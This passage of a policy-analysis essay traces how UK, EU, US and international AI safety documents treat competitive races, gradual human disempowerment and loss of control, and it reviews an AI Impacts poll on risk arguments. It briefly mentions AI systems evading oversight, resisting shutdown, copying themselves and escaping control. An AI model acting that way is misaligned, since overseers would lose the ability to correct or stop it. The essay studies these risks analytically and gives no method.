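The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared in October 2023, contains the economic reasoning that the second step predicts. It compares unsafe AI to carbon emissions, because in both cases the harm falls largely on people other than the company responsible, and warns that competition could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety.

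The sources for this passage include a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and a 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. Officials could therefore draw on an older literature about races, which does not depend on AI systems evolving. That literature supports the selection argument's premise that competitors fail to agree on limits, but it contains little about which traits would spread.

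The discussion paper's section on loss of control is much closer to the institution version. It opens with people handing important decisions to AI "due to economic and geopolitical incentives". As production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control costs more. Society may drift from its long-term interests without any developer intending it, and people may struggle to stop the drift even if they notice it. *Gradual Disempowerment* made a fuller version of this case 15 months later.

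A note to the passage cites Christiano's 2019 essay and Critch's 2021 post, and Christiano was on the panel that reviewed the paper. So officials got the argument from researchers, whereas the proposed explanation requires official demand to have influenced researchers. The note does not cite Hendrycks's paper. Elsewhere, the UK government quotes the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had published in May. That statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no mechanism.

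A rough word count shows how much room each subject received.

| Subject in the 2023 discussion paper | Words, to the nearest 50 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that actively reduce human control | 800 |
| Cyberattacks | 750 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 400 |
| People handing over control | 250 |
| Weak incentives and races between developers | 200 |

Officials gave handover and races together slightly more space than biological and chemical weapons, a lot for ideas that had been marginal a few years earlier. But they gave systems that seek influence for themselves three times as much space as handover. They were evidently willing to write about the goals of a hypothetical mind, though they called the risk "hotly disputed".

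The UK government published the paper to inform discussion at the summit and said it did not represent government policy. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the governments signed, was narrower. It names deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It does not mention races between developers, gradual handover or selection.

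One possible reason is that the United States and China both signed. A declaration that blamed competition between states would have blamed some of its own signatories, whereas every government can condemn a terrorist with a biological weapon. This is a guess, since a short text that 28 countries must accept will leave out many things.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which accompanied the summit, also dealt with companies one at a time, encouraging leading developers to publish their safety policies. Publication lets companies copy one another's precautions, as Anthropic hoped they would. But the discussion paper had just warned that a company might be unable to maintain strict standards that its rivals did not share.

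### Reports, codes and laws since 2025

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for 30 countries, distinguishes two ways of losing control of AI. In the summary by the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, active loss of control means that AI systems undermine human control. Passive loss of control means that people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

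A report with wide official backing thus treated competitive pressure as an accepted cause of losing control of AI. It came out in the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it cannot have taken the idea from the published paper.

Official documents also warn of the opposite problem, too little competition. The 2025 report's separate section on market concentration notes that three companies provide 67% of the world's cloud computing and that few firms can afford to train leading models. A flaw in one dominant system could therefore disrupt banks, hospitals and other services at once. The UK's discussion paper, after warning about races, adds that too little competition could reduce innovation and consumer choice.

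The usual remedy for concentration is to help smaller firms compete. If the selection argument is right, this could make matters worse by adding competitors and variety. The familiar vocabulary of market failure makes competition easier to discuss, but an official who thinks in those terms may reach conclusions that someone worried about selection would oppose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains material relevant to the institution version in several chapters. According to its section on jobs, competitive pressure to automate could grow as AI becomes cheaper. A section on human autonomy is about individuals. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

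These findings make passive loss of control more believable, but they are poor evidence for selection. The doctors lost some of their skill and the participants let errors pass without pressure from competitors, so the same could happen at a monopoly that used the same tools.

Almost all the technical remedies for loss of control in the 2026 report concern misaligned systems. Researchers could examine a model's internal workings, monitor its written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, or use one AI to supervise another. None of these would help a company that tries to keep up with competitors by handing decisions to an AI that does what it is told.

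*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further in recognising the problem. It lists research on "systemic loss of control risks" among recent developments and accepts that loss of control could involve many AI systems. For measurement, however, it focuses on what individual systems can do, such as copying themselves or resisting shutdown. Self-copying is relevant to the feral AI that Boudry and Müller argued about, but measuring it doesn't show whether firms and states are coming to need people less.

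Binding and semi-binding rules are narrower still. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Competition might cause that, but the code requires each developer to assess its own model.

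California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system that evades its developer's control could meet this definition, but gradual disempowerment could not, however bad it became, because it doesn't happen in a single incident.

### What the American public made of the argument

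The second step assumes that arguments about competition appeal to people outside the field. Grace and Young, who compiled the AI Impacts list of ten arguments, tested something close to this on members of the US public in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024).

Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. The eleventh argument was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

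Of the 500 people in the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%. Multi-agent dynamics, the argument that includes selection, was among the weakest at raising estimates. The argument about music ranked third from the bottom on that measure but third from the top when people rated how compelling the arguments were. Perhaps they agreed that AI would make music without considering how this related to extinction.

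The arguments that did best described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including the use of catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. People responded more to familiar human problems than to hostile machines, which gives the second step some support. The "loss of control via inferiority" argument, which covers part of the institution version, also did better than the argument about multi-agent dynamics.

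The wording may have hurt the multi-agent argument. Its entry on the AI Impacts list refers to "selection pressure for the success of any behavior that survives well", which is hard to follow for someone new to the idea. Hendrycks's example of a chief executive might have been more persuasive. Grace and Young, who found the argument among the least convincing themselves, also expected it to do badly.

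The ranking deserves little weight. About 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments. At the overall rates, nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, a net gain of two. Chance would typically shift that net figure by about four in either direction, so an average argument could easily rank among the best or worst. Small changes in method also affected the results. In the first poll, which printed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them.

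Grace and Young call the exercise "small and scrappy". It found no sign that selection arguments are unusually persuasive to outsiders, which is some evidence against the proposed mechanism. But officials may respond differently from a random sample of Americans, because they have more time to read, can question the author, and may prefer an argument that suggests a policy to one that frightens them more.

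### An argument without a culprit or a test

Other AI risks give a regulator more to do. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems in areas that include cyber, chemistry and biology. A tester can set a model a hacking task, record whether it succeeds, and ask the developer to add safeguards. The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in 2025 to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications.

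The institution version offers no comparable test. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI system that makes good decisions. The bank breaks no law, and its customers may get cheaper loans. If ten thousand other organisations also replace staff with AI, people could lose much of their influence over the economy. But no single replacement makes a noticeable difference, so a regulator would have trouble deciding whom to fine or when.

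The obvious reply is to compare the problem to climate change, as the UK's discussion paper does. No single car journey causes a heatwave, yet governments can tax fuel. They could also tax automation, or require a person to approve certain decisions. But officials can measure carbon emissions, and a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, while nobody has a comparable unit for human influence. Requiring approval also does little if the person no longer reads what they approve.

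Asking governments to act on the institution version is also difficult because states are among the institutions that may come to need people less. An official who accepts the argument has to restrain their own government's use of AI in tax offices and armies while other countries keep using it. Controlling what a private company releases requires much less of the state.

British officials seem to find the active kind of danger easier to take up. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate in January 2026. A Conservative peer had requested the debate after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The Library explains passive loss of control and the competitive pressure behind it, but the two AI Security Institute teams it describes both deal with systems that might behave badly. One designs ways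 to stop AI from undermining its supervisors, and the other funds research on making AI follow human intentions.

The outside proposals in the briefing have a similar emphasis. Researchers at RAND recommend ways to detect and contain a system that has escaped control. The campaign group ControlAI, which has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI. Even Hendrycks's own organisation mostly recommends measures for dealing with escaped systems, including an international off switch and legal liability for cloud companies that host them. Officials seem to have drawn on his organisation's work without making selection their main subject.

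The agent version is easier for a regulator to use. A government could impose fines much like those in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market on companies whose agents cheat, or require every developer to correct a known fault.

If official demand were driving the revival, the agent version should therefore have gained more than the institution version after 2023. But the main paper on the agent version came out before the summit, and the fullest statement of the institution version appeared more than a year after the summit. The growing number of governance researchers may have given the institution version more readers, but people writing to meet official demand would probably have chosen a problem that officials could test for.
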